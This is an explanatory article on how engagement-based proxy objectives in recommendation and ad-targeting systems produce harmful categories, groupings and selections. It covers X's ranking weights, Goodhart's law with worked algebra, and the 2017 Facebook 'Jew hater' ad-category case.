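# How proxy objectives in recommendation and ad targeting systems produce harmful outputs

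## How recommendation and ad targeting systems work, and what a harmful output is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, videos, products or accounts for each user of an online service. A targeting system is software that determines who is eligible to see an advert, or who is shown it. Together, these systems select most of what people see when they open Facebook, TikTok or YouTube.

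Recommendation and ad targeting systems work by optimising a number. The companies that run them want satisfied users and paying advertisers, but they can't measure satisfaction directly, so engineers have the software maximise something they can measure, such as the predicted chance of a click. A measurable quantity used in place of the real goal is called a proxy objective. For example, a library that wants readers to enjoy its books might count loans because it can't measure enjoyment.

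Most commercial feeds use engagement as the proxy, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and follows. If someone watches a cousin's wedding video to the end, likes it and forwards it to an aunt, the system records the watch time, the like and the share, but not whether the viewer thought the time was well spent.

### How a recommender fills a feed

A single service usually runs many recommenders. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025) lists feeds, comment sections, account suggestions, notifications and video autoplay among the places where platforms use them, and counts accounts, groups and adverts as "items" alongside posts. The code is mostly proprietary, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common structure pieced together from company posts, staff papers, journalism and leaks. Moderation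 removes banned items from the pool. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each of these, re-ranking adjusts the order for variety, and the user sees the top of the list.

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. According to X, when a user opens the app, the software first fetches their recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, mainly from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from everyone else's posts, which it searches using embeddings.

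An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, so that similar ones lie close together. If every dish on a menu had one number for sweetness and one for chilli heat, a vindaloo would be close to a jalfrezi and far from a cheesecake. Real embeddings are longer (the small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers), and their values are learned in training, without an engineer deciding what each number means. X's software turns the woman's history into one embedding and each post into another, then retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match hers.

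Engineers can also use closeness to form groups. Unsupervised clustering groups users or items by similarity alone, without labels from people, much as someone might sort buttons into piles of similar ones without naming the piles.

The software discards duplicates, old posts, posts the woman wrote or has already seen, and posts that contain words or come from accounts she has muted. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely she is to take each of fifteen actions, such as liking or reporting it. A formula combines these predictions into one score, which rises with the predicted chance of likes and shares and falls with that of blocks and reports. The software lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that one account does not fill the screen, and selects the highest-scoring posts. A last filter removes spam, violent posts and posts that have since been deleted.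 Adverts and suggestions of whom to follow come from separate sources.

X runs separate classifiers for spam and rule violations, but its ranking is based on engagement history. The company reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so the model learns what is relevant to each user from past behaviour.

The woman then pauses on one post, replies to another and scrolls past the rest. The software adds these actions to the history it fetches the next time she opens the app, and they also become training data. Thorburn and colleagues explain that engineers train the prediction models on historical engagement, with the aim of making accurate predictions. By that measure, a model that correctly predicts that a user will stop and stare at a distressing video is a good model. Recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour is used to train the models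 that make later ones, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

### How an advert reaches its viewers

In advertising, the platform also has a paying customer, the advertiser. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), a study of Facebook, divides the process into ad creation by the advertiser and ad delivery by the platform.

Suppose a gym wants new members. Its owner uploads a picture and some text, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as views, clicks or sales. The owner also selects an audience. They can choose from a menu of ages, places, interests and audience categories, which are named groups of users. Ali and colleagues cite research that found over 1,000 well-defined attributes on Facebook and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones. The owner can also upload the email addresses of current members and ask the platform to find similar people, which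 Facebook calls a lookalike audience.

Once the platform has reviewed the advert, delivery can begin. Each time a user opens the app and an advert space becomes available, the gym competes with every other advertiser whose audience includes that person. Meta (2024), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a retrieval stage that reduces tens of millions of adverts to a few thousand before larger models rank them. Instagram tells its users that the auction winner is the advert with the highest total value, a score that combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and a rating of the advert's quality. A lower bid can therefore beat a higher one if the platform predicts that the user is more likely to respond to that advert. This estimate has the same role in advertising as predicted engagement has in a feed, and it also improves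 as people click, buy or hide adverts.

So the gym's owner decides who is eligible to see the advert, and the platform chooses which of those people to show it to. If 50,000 people are eligible and the budget covers 5,000, the platform selects one in ten.

Advertisers on Meta have been losing control over who sees their ads. Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, a page for developers updated in June 2026, lists about twenty goals, including clicks and app installs, for which the company automatically widens interest and lookalike targeting beyond what the advertiser chose. Location, age, gender and exclusions stay as the advertiser set them. According to PPC Land's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), a trade guide to Meta's automated advertising products, a more automated setting treats whatever audience the advertiser enters as a suggestion, and only location and minimum age remain hard limits in practice.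 The same guide puts the annualized revenue of Meta's automated campaigns above $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly a third of the company's annualized advertising revenue for that quarter. Older research on the targeting options Facebook offered advertisers thus describes a part of the system that now matters less.

### Why companies optimise proxies

The earliest recommenders relied on users' ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop with platform staff and researchers, traces the history back to GroupLens, a 1990s system that let readers of online discussion groups rate posts with a single keystroke. Netflix began with star ratings. Most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, so designers turned to what users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product.

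Platforms still get few direct answers from users. Workshop participants who ran recommenders told Partnership on AI that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. Surveys are little better, because people who receive too many stop replying, and those who do reply differ from those who don't. A platform can train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, but the predictions are rough. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that on one platform predicted and actual answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

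Behavioural data, by contrast, is plentiful and takes no effort from the user, but it is ambiguous. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a user who ignored an item may never have seen it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that clicks and views over-represent quick emotional reactions compared with considered ones.

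How quickly an outcome can be measured also affects the choice of objective. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company sets objectives. The highest level is goals for the whole firm, such as revenue or daily users. Teams have targets that run for six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout, a group of users who did not receive the new features. Below that, engineers usually test a feature for a week or two before launching it. At the lowest level, the ranking software predicts outcomes such as the chance of a click. Each level needs a quicker measure than the one above it. A click is recorded within seconds, but logs don't show whether a person is glad a year later that they spent their evenings on an app.

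Platforms have reasons to rank by engagement. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months, as Cunningham and colleagues recount. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote that paper, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who come back to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Even the BBC, a public broadcaster, relies on engagement for its recommendations. Companies funded by advertising have an extra reason, since more time on the app lets them sell more adverts and collect more data for targeting. The 2020 experiments show that engagement ranking keeps people on the app, but because time spent only measures use, they don't show whether people are better off there.

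Designers choose the proxy. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, compared five large platforms and found that a feed's output depends heavily on the goals its designers pick. In 2012, YouTube changed its goal from clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time.

### Three kinds of harmful output

A harmful output is a category, grouping, suggestion or ranking that injures someone or makes injury easier, whether or not anyone intended it. They fall into three kinds, depending on which part of the system produces them.

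A harmful category is a named group that a platform should not offer to advertisers, such as the "Jew hater" category that Facebook's advertising menu once contained. Such categories arise when software turns profile entries or behaviour into options for advertisers. Because the category has a name, a person could spot it by reading the list, if the list were short enough. It can also go unused for years, posing a risk without yet having harmed anyone.

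A harmful grouping brings together people or items that should be kept apart. For example, Instagram's follow suggestions directed adults with a sexual interest in children to children's accounts. The grouping may have no readable name and exist only as two embeddings that lie close together, a numbered cluster, or a lookalike audience. It can be harmful even when the similarity is real. A system may group a recovering gambler with a betting tipster because both watch a lot of football, but it still shouldn't introduce them.

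Ranking systems and ad auctions make harmful selections when they match people with the wrong items. A video about strict dieting may have no effect on most adults but do considerable harm to a teenager with an eating disorder. A job advert may have faultless content but reach hardly any women. A moderator who inspects only the video or advert will find little to object to, because the harm depends on who does or doesn't see it. Harm can also come from how much people see. Moehring and colleagues include compulsive use and lost sleep among the harms of recommenders, and these can occur even when no single item is objectionable.

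That paper sorts harms by what happens to the user: harmful content, harmful usage, harmful contact and harmful use of personal information. This works well for counting injuries, but sorting harmful outputs into categories, groupings and selections is more useful for finding the cause, although one fault can produce all three. If software labels a bad cluster and puts it on an advertiser's menu, the cluster becomes a harmful category. If a recommender draws candidates from the same cluster, it makes harmful selections.

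### Unintended output and deliberate misuse

All three kinds can occur without ill will, unlike deliberate misuse, in which an advertiser or user sets out to injure or exclude people and finds a feature that serves the purpose. Ali and colleagues draw this distinction for advertising. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a news organisation, showed that they could buy housing adverts on Facebook that explicitly excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". A landlord who did the same would be discriminating on purpose. Ali and colleagues instead studied adverts that reach a skewed audience although the advertiser asked for a broad one and may never learn of the skew. This skewed delivery would remain even if every advertiser and user acted in good faith, whereas the landlord's exclusion would disappear.

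In practice the two often overlap. An advertising category for antisemites does most of its damage when somebody uses it to reach them. A recommender can promote people and groups who harass others or make sexual advances, although, as Moehring and colleagues point out, it does neither itself. It can also suggest potential victims to an abuser who would otherwise have had to search for them.

People can also exploit the proxy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Facebook that administrators outside America, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular groups and pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement, which was what the ranking software rewarded.

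## Why optimising a measurable stand-in can work against the real goal

A proxy objective usually helps at first. People tend to like good posts, so a feed sorted by predicted likes should be better than one in random order. The proxy becomes less reliable when software searches millions of posts for the highest score, because a very high score may come from something other than quality.

### The ranking score

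Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that most major platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each action, such as a like, by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

The company's staff set the weights.

In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish the weights its ranking algorithm gives to different kinds of engagement. Social Media Today's *X (formerly Twitter) open source algorithm ranking factors* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* puts a reply at 27 retweets. Narayanan says the company had already changed the file once since its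 release, which may explain the difference.

Suppose a user follows a plumber and a pundit. The plumber's post explains how to fix a dripping tap, and the model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like it and a 1% chance that they will reply. The pundit's post insults people who rent their homes. Its predicted chance of a like is 4%, but its chance of a reply is 5%, because insults tend to draw replies. The 2023 weights are 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so the plumber's post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185 and the pundit's scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.695. The pundit's post ranks first with nearly four times the score, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. This can happen even if every prediction is accurate, because the formula counts angry replies the same as any others.

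### What X's latest code does

On 13 August 2026 X added its current weights to its public code. A like was still worth 0.5, but a reply had fallen to 5. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports that the largest reward, 20, went to sharing a post by copying its link. The insult still wins under these weights, by a smaller margin:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
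|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber's advice | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.185 | 0.10 |
| Pundit's insult | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.695 | 0.27 |

The code also contains large penalties. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists weights of −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day explaining that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score.

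These penalties could move the plumber's post back above the insult. The insult's score is 0.17 higher, so it would fall below the plumber's post if its predicted chance of a "not interested" click were about 0.4 percentage points higher. But this only works if people who dislike such insults press that button instead of arguing.

X has kept adjusting the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a release that came after 24 November 2026, Mick found that the value of a like had risen to 0.708 and the "not interested" penalty had grown to −55.72. The software now also looks up labels on posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. The public code omits the last switch for this change, so Mick could not confirm that it is on. If it is, and if X's spam check recognises an insult as a bid for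 replies, the insult would keep only its points for likes and rank below the plumber's post.

The formula has also come to give more weight to passive behaviour. Narayanan was glad that the 2023 version left out viewing time, because he expected that rewarding it would promote posts people can't help staring at. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another AI-assisted reading, reports that by August 2026 the code gave each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. At that rate, 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. The same article counts about sixty separate predictions, whereas X had listed fifteen in May.

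### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the measure and the goal don't match exactly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person in town is probably not the best player. Similarly, the video with the longest watch time is probably good, but some of that watch time is probably due to chance, perhaps because some viewers fell asleep with it on.

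In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the real goal over the usual range but not outside it. Someone who watches 40 minutes of cooking videos a night probably enjoys them more than someone who watches five, but someone who watches for six hours may have insomnia. A recommender that raises watch time pushes people towards the range where it has the least data. *Embedded Agency* describes the change in behaviour as sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than the regressional effect.

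Causal Goodhart occurs when a third factor drives both the measure and the goal, so that raising the measure leaves the goal unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models optimised against a learned score, illustrates this with the length of answers. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. On a social network, close friends comment on each other's posts and also enjoy them. If the platform promotes whatever draws comments from strangers, it gets more comments, but without the friendship that made the posts enjoyable.

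*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial Goodhart as the case where adversaries game the chosen proxy. For example, a creator who posts "comment YES if you love your mum" will collect plenty of comments. X shares revenue with some creators, which makes such tricks profitable. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that the company uses its AI system Grok to remove accounts from the revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement.

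*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models the contest between creators as a game in which each decides how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks. Both raise engagement, but tricks make the content less pleasant, and users leave if it is no longer worth their time. The model predicts that creators who use more tricks will also invest more in quality, because they have to make up for the annoyance. The paper also reports this correlation in Twitter data.

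In the model, making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for the annoyance. Ranking by engagement can even leave users worse off than random recommendations, because competing creators may keep adding tricks until their content is barely worth opening.

### How much a high score is worth

A little algebra shows how large the regressional effect is. Let V be an item's real value to the user, E the error in measuring it, and M = V + E the score. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so an average item has a value of zero. How much value should a designer expect from an item that scores m?

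The covariance of two quantities measures how far they vary together. Since the error is unrelated to the value, the covariance of V and M is just var(V), and the variance of M is var(V) + var(E). Call the ratio of these two numbers b, and consider V − bM, the part of the value that the score doesn't account for. Its covariance with M is var(V) − b × (var(V) + var(E)), which is zero. For quantities built from independent normal variables in this way, zero covariance means independence, so V − bM averages zero whatever the score. The expected value of an item with score m is therefore bm, or:

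expected value = m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

If value and error have equal variance, an item that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and the other 2 is expected error. If the error has three times the variance of the value, the same item has an expected value of 1. In both cases a higher score still predicts a better item, so ranking by score helps, but by less than the scores suggest.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a designer can correct for it by shrinking each score. Shrinking changes the order only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a new video might score 4 based on a few dozen views, with a b of one quarter, while an older video scores 3 with a b of one half. Multiplying each score by its b gives expected values of 1 and 1.5, so the older video should rank higher.

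This mild result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes enormous ones rare. Heavy-tailed errors are usually small but occasionally gigantic. Suppose most videos score between 0 and 10, largely on merit, but shops leave one video in 10,000 playing on a loop all day, which lifts its score above 1,000. A catalogue of ten million videos will contain about 1,000 of these. If the recommender takes the top 500, all of them will be looped videos, which are no better than average.

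*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there means a worse item on average.

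When errors tend to be larger for more harmful items, higher-scoring items can have lower expected value, even without heavy tails. Let c be the covariance of V and E, and assume that the two are jointly normal. The same steps then give an expected value of m × (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2c). If c is less than −var(V), the numerator is negative, so expected value falls as the score rises. With var(V) = 1, var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, an item that scores 4 has an expected value of −1, and each extra point lowers that by 0.25. A feed would behave like this if the posts that draw far more engagement than they deserve were mostly harmful. Nobody can detect this problem from engagement logs, because they record M but not V.

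### Goals left out of the objective

Some errors come from goals that the designers care about but left out of the objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled a person who values several things and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. In their model, more of each thing is always better, but all compete for the same limited resources. If the machine keeps optimising, it drives everything outside its objective down to the minimum, because the resources those things use could go to something the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved under what conditions this makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Broadly, it happens when things matter more the scarcer they become.

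For example, suppose someone has ten free hours at the weekend to divide between an app and their friends, and their well-being is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each. With one hour on the app and nine with friends, well-being is about 2.2. It rises to 3.2 when the hours are equal, so a recommender that maximises app time does some good at first, and a test that ended at five hours would be a success. But as the recommender keeps increasing app time, well-being falls back to 2.2 at nine hours on the app, and to −2.3 when only 36 seconds remain for friends.

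Real platforms don't optimise without limit, because staff revise the objective and users close the app. The theorem therefore describes the direction in which optimisation pushes, but it is not a forecast of what will happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective as one remedy. Their other remedy is to have the machine leave unchanged anything the objective omits.

### Does engagement reveal what people want?

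The main defence of engagement ranking is that choices are the best evidence of what people want, an idea economists call revealed preference. On this view, a user who watches two hours of wrestling wants wrestling, and a platform that offers documentaries instead is patronising. The defence has some force, since people may ask for documentaries in a survey because it sounds better.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, doubt that each user has a single preference to reveal. They model a user with an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the impulsive side may go straight on to the next. If it doesn't, the considered side decides whether to stay or do something better. The platform aims to make the user happy but can observe only how long they stay.

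A long session can mean that the content is worthwhile or only that it is hard to put down. Whether more engagement makes users happier depends on which of these qualities the platform has increased. If the platform makes its content steadily more compulsive, engagement rises until the user decides, on reflection, that the app isn't worth opening at all and quits. A test lasting a week or two would capture only the rise, and so would favour the changes that later drove the user away.

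*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that a system that optimises predicted behaviour will tend to concentrate on quick, impulsive reactions, because these vary less from person to person and so are easier to predict.

People can also choose only from what they are shown. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar modelled a platform that doesn't know at first which users like popular content and which belong to a minority with niche tastes. On each visit, the user picks the best of the recommended items or goes elsewhere. The platform records the choice but not how much the user enjoyed the item. A jazz fan who is offered only pop songs may pick one every time, and the platform will treat those picks as evidence that recommending pop works.

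Besbes and colleagues found that optimising engagement in this setting can greatly reduce users' utility. The platform could fix this with little loss of engagement because it can recommend several items at once. By mixing some niche items in with the popular ones early on, it could find the jazz fans. For a sufficiently patient platform, this policy came close to the best possible result on both utility and engagement.

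Choices also depend on what other people have already chosen. *Functional Misalignment* recounts the MusicLab experiment, in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by previous downloads. Early leads grew, and the same song could succeed in one group and flop in another under identical conditions. The researchers measured each song's quality in a control group, but it predicted popularity poorly. Downloads reflected both the order of the list and people's taste.

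Revealed preference is therefore most convincing for deliberate choices among known alternatives, such as buying a film or renewing a subscription year after year, and least convincing for watching another ten seconds of video. But even a perfectly rational user's choices reveal only that user's own preferences.

### Why the score misses harm to other people

Every prediction in the ranking score concerns the user who will see the post. Harm to someone else affects the score only if it changes what that user does. Suppose a pupil films a classmate falling over and posts the video. Five hundred other pupils are likely to laugh, watch it twice and share it, so it gets a high score in each of their feeds. The classmate may be mortified or amused, but the scores are the same either way unless the classmate's reaction would change what the viewers do. Predicting the viewers' behaviour more accurately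 wouldn't help, because the score would still leave out the effect on the classmate.

In the earlier algebra, let U be the viewer's benefit and H the harm to others, so the value that matters is V = U − H. A score that measures U perfectly overstates V by exactly H, so its error is largest for the most harmful items. Ranking by U leaves the average harm unchanged if viewers' enjoyment is unrelated to the harm, but raises it if viewers enjoy things that hurt other people.

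The classmate can report the video, but this may do little to its ranking. Antipov explains that on X, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. This rule stops groups from burying a post by sharing a link and reporting it together, but it also weakens a report from a victim who got the link from a friend. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that reports could still matter through moderation and other systems outside the formula.

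Twitter's 2023 formula included one action by someone other than the viewer, the author's response to a reply, and gave it the largest weight. But this also measured engagement, so an author who answered an insult with another could earn the post as much credit as one who said thank you.

The measures used to suggest accounts and target adverts can also leave out effects on other people. The chance that an adult will follow a suggested account doesn't measure the effect on the child who owns it, and the chance that a man will click on a job advert doesn't measure the effect on a woman who never sees it.

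### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is good enough if choosing the highest-scoring items still serves the real goal, given how small a share of items the system selects. This is a stricter test than whether the proxy and the goal agree overall. In the looping-video example, the score was a fair guide for 9,999 of every 10,000 videos, yet the top 500 were no better than a random sample.

Designers can ask people to judge a sample of the top-ranked items, which should expose heavy-tailed errors and errors correlated with harm. To find out whether raising the measure also raises the goal, they need an experiment that changes the ranking for some users and then measures the goal itself, for instance by asking those users months later whether their time was well spent. Harm to people outside the experiment needs a separate check, since contented users won't report it. A proxy that passes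 these checks may still fail later as creators learn what the software rewards. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that the strong form of the law may apply to essentially any algorithm that modifies the complex environment it works in.

How good a proxy is also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. The number of viewers who finish a programme is a decent proxy for a broadcaster ranking its own programmes, because editors have approved every programme, producers have little opportunity to game the ranking, and a mistake means someone watches a dull programme. The chance that a user will accept a follow suggestion is a much worse proxy when the suggested accounts can include children's, however accurately the software predicts it, because one bad match can put a child in contact with an abuser.

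## How advertising categories are generated automatically

Until September 2017, advertisers on Facebook could target people listed under "Jew hater". Facebook's software, not an employee, had created this category from users' profiles, because the company offered advertisers almost any phrase that people used to describe their work or education. A phrase's appearance in a profile served as a proxy for an audience that some business would want to reach.

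### From a profile to a category on sale

Facebook profiles had fields for a user's school, field of study, employer and job title, and people could type anything into them. According to MarTech's *Facebook yanks education, employment, field of study and job title targeting*, a trade-press article, software grouped users who had entered identical text and made each group an audience category. For example, people who typed "nurse" were grouped into a category that a nursing magazine could easily use to find readers. The software could create these categories without interpreting what the text meant.

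According to MarTech, the software selected entries that thousands of people shared. That description can't be quite right, because reporters found categories with only one member. The software counted the members of each group, but it didn't exclude a phrase from the list for having very few.

According to *Self-Reported Targeting*, a Facebook notice to developers (Dunn, 2017), the list contained more than 3 million terms from these boxes by September 2017. Facebook left it to software to move phrases from the profiles to the list, although that was the time to check what each phrase meant, before any advertiser could see it.

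Once a phrase had become a category, it was only a label with a count of users. When an advertiser typed a few letters into the search box, autocomplete suggested matching categories. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) describes this search box and the tool's "potential reach", an estimate of how many users fit the chosen audience. If the estimate was high enough, the advertiser could submit the advert for approval.

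Ad approval gave Facebook a second chance to notice the words in the category names, but reviewers seem to have looked mainly at the adverts. Los Angeles Times reporters bought harmless test adverts aimed at Nazi-themed audiences, and Facebook later told them that such adverts wouldn't have alarmed the team that checks ad content. Other staff were responsible for the categories.

### ProPublica's test

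In September 2017, ProPublica reporters searched Facebook's ad-buying tool for "Jew hater" and found a category of 2,274 people. That was too few to target with an ad, so the tool suggested adding "Second Amendment" (the US constitutional amendment that protects gun ownership), which would have raised the audience to 119,000. ProPublica presumed that the software had found a correlation between antisemitism and enthusiasm for guns. That may be right, but the tool might also suggest a large category whenever an audience is too small.

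The reporters chose other categories instead, most of them hateful phrases that the tool suggested as they typed. The audience for their first advert looked like this:

| Category | Shown to advertisers as | People |
|---|---|---|
| "Jew hater" | Field of study | 2,274 |
| "How to burn Jews" | Field of study | 2 |
| "History of 'why jews ruin the world'" | Field of study | 1 |
| "Hitler did nothing wrong" | Field of study | 15 |
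| "German Schutzstaffel" (the SS) | Employer | 3,194 |
| "Nazi Party" | Employer | 2,449 |
| National Democratic Party of Germany | Interest | 194,600 |

The first six categories added up to 7,935 people, which was still below the minimum audience size. Adding the seventh, for people interested in a German far-right party, took the audience over the minimum.

ProPublica paid $30 for three adverts that promoted its own articles and posts, and Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes. They reached 5,897 people and drew 101 clicks. The approval screen showed the category "Jew hater" as "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for antisemitism. ProPublica bought the second and third adverts to check that this was the same category, and the system again replaced the phrase with a word for antisemitism. Some part of the software had apparently linked the phrase to its meaning, but Facebook still sold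 the adverts.

The 5,897 people were not all self-declared antisemites. People interested in the German party outnumbered everyone else in the first advert's audience by more than 24 to one, and some of them may have been following the party's court cases or voting against it. The test proved that the categories existed and that advertisers could buy them, but it gives little idea of how many antisemites an advertiser could have reached.

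Advertisers could use even the smallest categories, because the minimum audience size applied only to the combined total. About an hour after ProPublica published, a reporter repeated the experiment for Slate's *Facebook’s Offensive Ad Targeting Options Go Far Beyond “Jew Haters”* (2017). Facebook had removed the phrases in ProPublica's article, but within minutes Slate found 18 more hateful categories, which together contained fewer than 1,000 people. One contained 123 people who had listed "Ku-Klux-Klan" as their employer, and others had one or two members. Slate added the same German party, which brought the audience to 135,000, and offered $20. Facebook approved the advert one minute later.

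A higher minimum audience size would have made the smallest categories harder to use, but it wouldn't have kept hateful phrases off the list offered to advertisers. If 100,000 people had typed "Jew hater", the category would have been large enough to sell by itself.

### Who wrote the labels

Facebook users wrote the words, and software automatically turned them into advertising categories, as ProPublica explained in a follow-up article. Facebook confirmed that the offensive entries came from the education and employer boxes. ProPublica had earlier reported that an algorithm created the categories, which can sound as though Facebook's software had worked out who hated Jews. An update to The Root's *Facebook Responds to Reports It Let Advertisers Target Nazis* (2017) went too far the other way, saying that no algorithm was involved.

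The software therefore only had to match text and did not need unsupervised clustering, which groups people by similarity. This made the fault easier to fix, because the offensive words existed before the category did and anyone who looked at the list could read them.

### Facebook's response

Facebook first removed the categories that ProPublica had asked about, then withdrew the self-reported fields altogether after Slate's article. Its *Updates to Our Ad Targeting* (2017) stressed that only a small percentage of people had entered offensive responses and that campaigns had targeted extremely few of them. Fox Business' *Facebook Looks to Curtail Ads Targeting Users Interested in Anti-Semitic Topics* quotes Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, as writing that the company had never anticipated this use of its tools and that "we did not find it ourselves". According to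 Jenkins' *Read Sheryl Sandberg's Full Letter Addressing Facebook's 'Jew-Haters' Ad Scandal* (2017), she promised tighter enforcement, more human review and a programme for users to report abuse.

Within a week, staff had reviewed and restored about 5,000 of the most commonly used terms, such as "nurse" and "marketer", or roughly one in 600 of the terms Facebook had removed. Dunn also announced that people would review new options before advertisers could see them.

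At ten seconds per term, one person would need about 14 hours to read 5,000 terms but more than 8,000 hours to read 3 million. In an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology consultancy, argued at the time that a couple of full-time employees could quickly read a list of tens of thousands of categories. Facebook's list was far longer, so the company had to shorten it before people could read it. Some honest advertisers, such as a supplier to a rare trade, probably lost their audiences as a result.

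Other labels were harder to judge. Benton Institute's *Facebook’s Ad-Targeting Problem, Captured in a Literal Shade of Gray* reports that on 27 September 2017, an advertiser who typed "confederate" could still select more than four million people interested in the Confederate States of America. That group presumably included historians and battlefield tourists as well as people who wish the Confederacy had won.

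### Interests inferred from behaviour

The Confederate category was an interest, and Facebook generated interests differently. *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019) explains that the company assigned each user interests based on their data and activity, and offered the same interests to advertisers. A user could therefore end up in a category without typing its name. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) cites a count of at least 2,092 potentially sensitive attributes, such as homosexuality and fascism, among the hundreds of thousands on offer.

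In late October 2018 a gunman murdered 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Days later the news site The Intercept found that advertisers could select 168,000 Facebook users interested in "white genocide conspiracy theory", an idea that had reportedly inspired the suspect. According to Gizmodo, Facebook's system had identified the category. The Intercept named its campaign "White Supremacy — Test", and Facebook approved it. Facebook's ad tool also suggested adding "South Africa", where false reports claimed that a white genocide was under way.

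This time the category had been through the kind of check Facebook promised in 2017. The company told Gizmodo that the term had passed its review that August and that a human makes the final decision on new interests. It called the approval a mistake but said advertisers had mostly used the category reasonably, for example to promote a university lecture on conspiracy culture.

An interest label covers everyone who engages with a topic, whatever they think of it. Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"* notes that about 157,000 of the 168,000 users in that category were outside the United States, mainly in Africa and Asia, and that some may have been bots. A reviewer will approve the label if they imagine it being used to advertise a lecture, but reject it if they imagine a white supremacist group using it to recruit. The wording alone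 isn't enough to decide whether to approve this label, though it would have been enough to reject "Jew hater".

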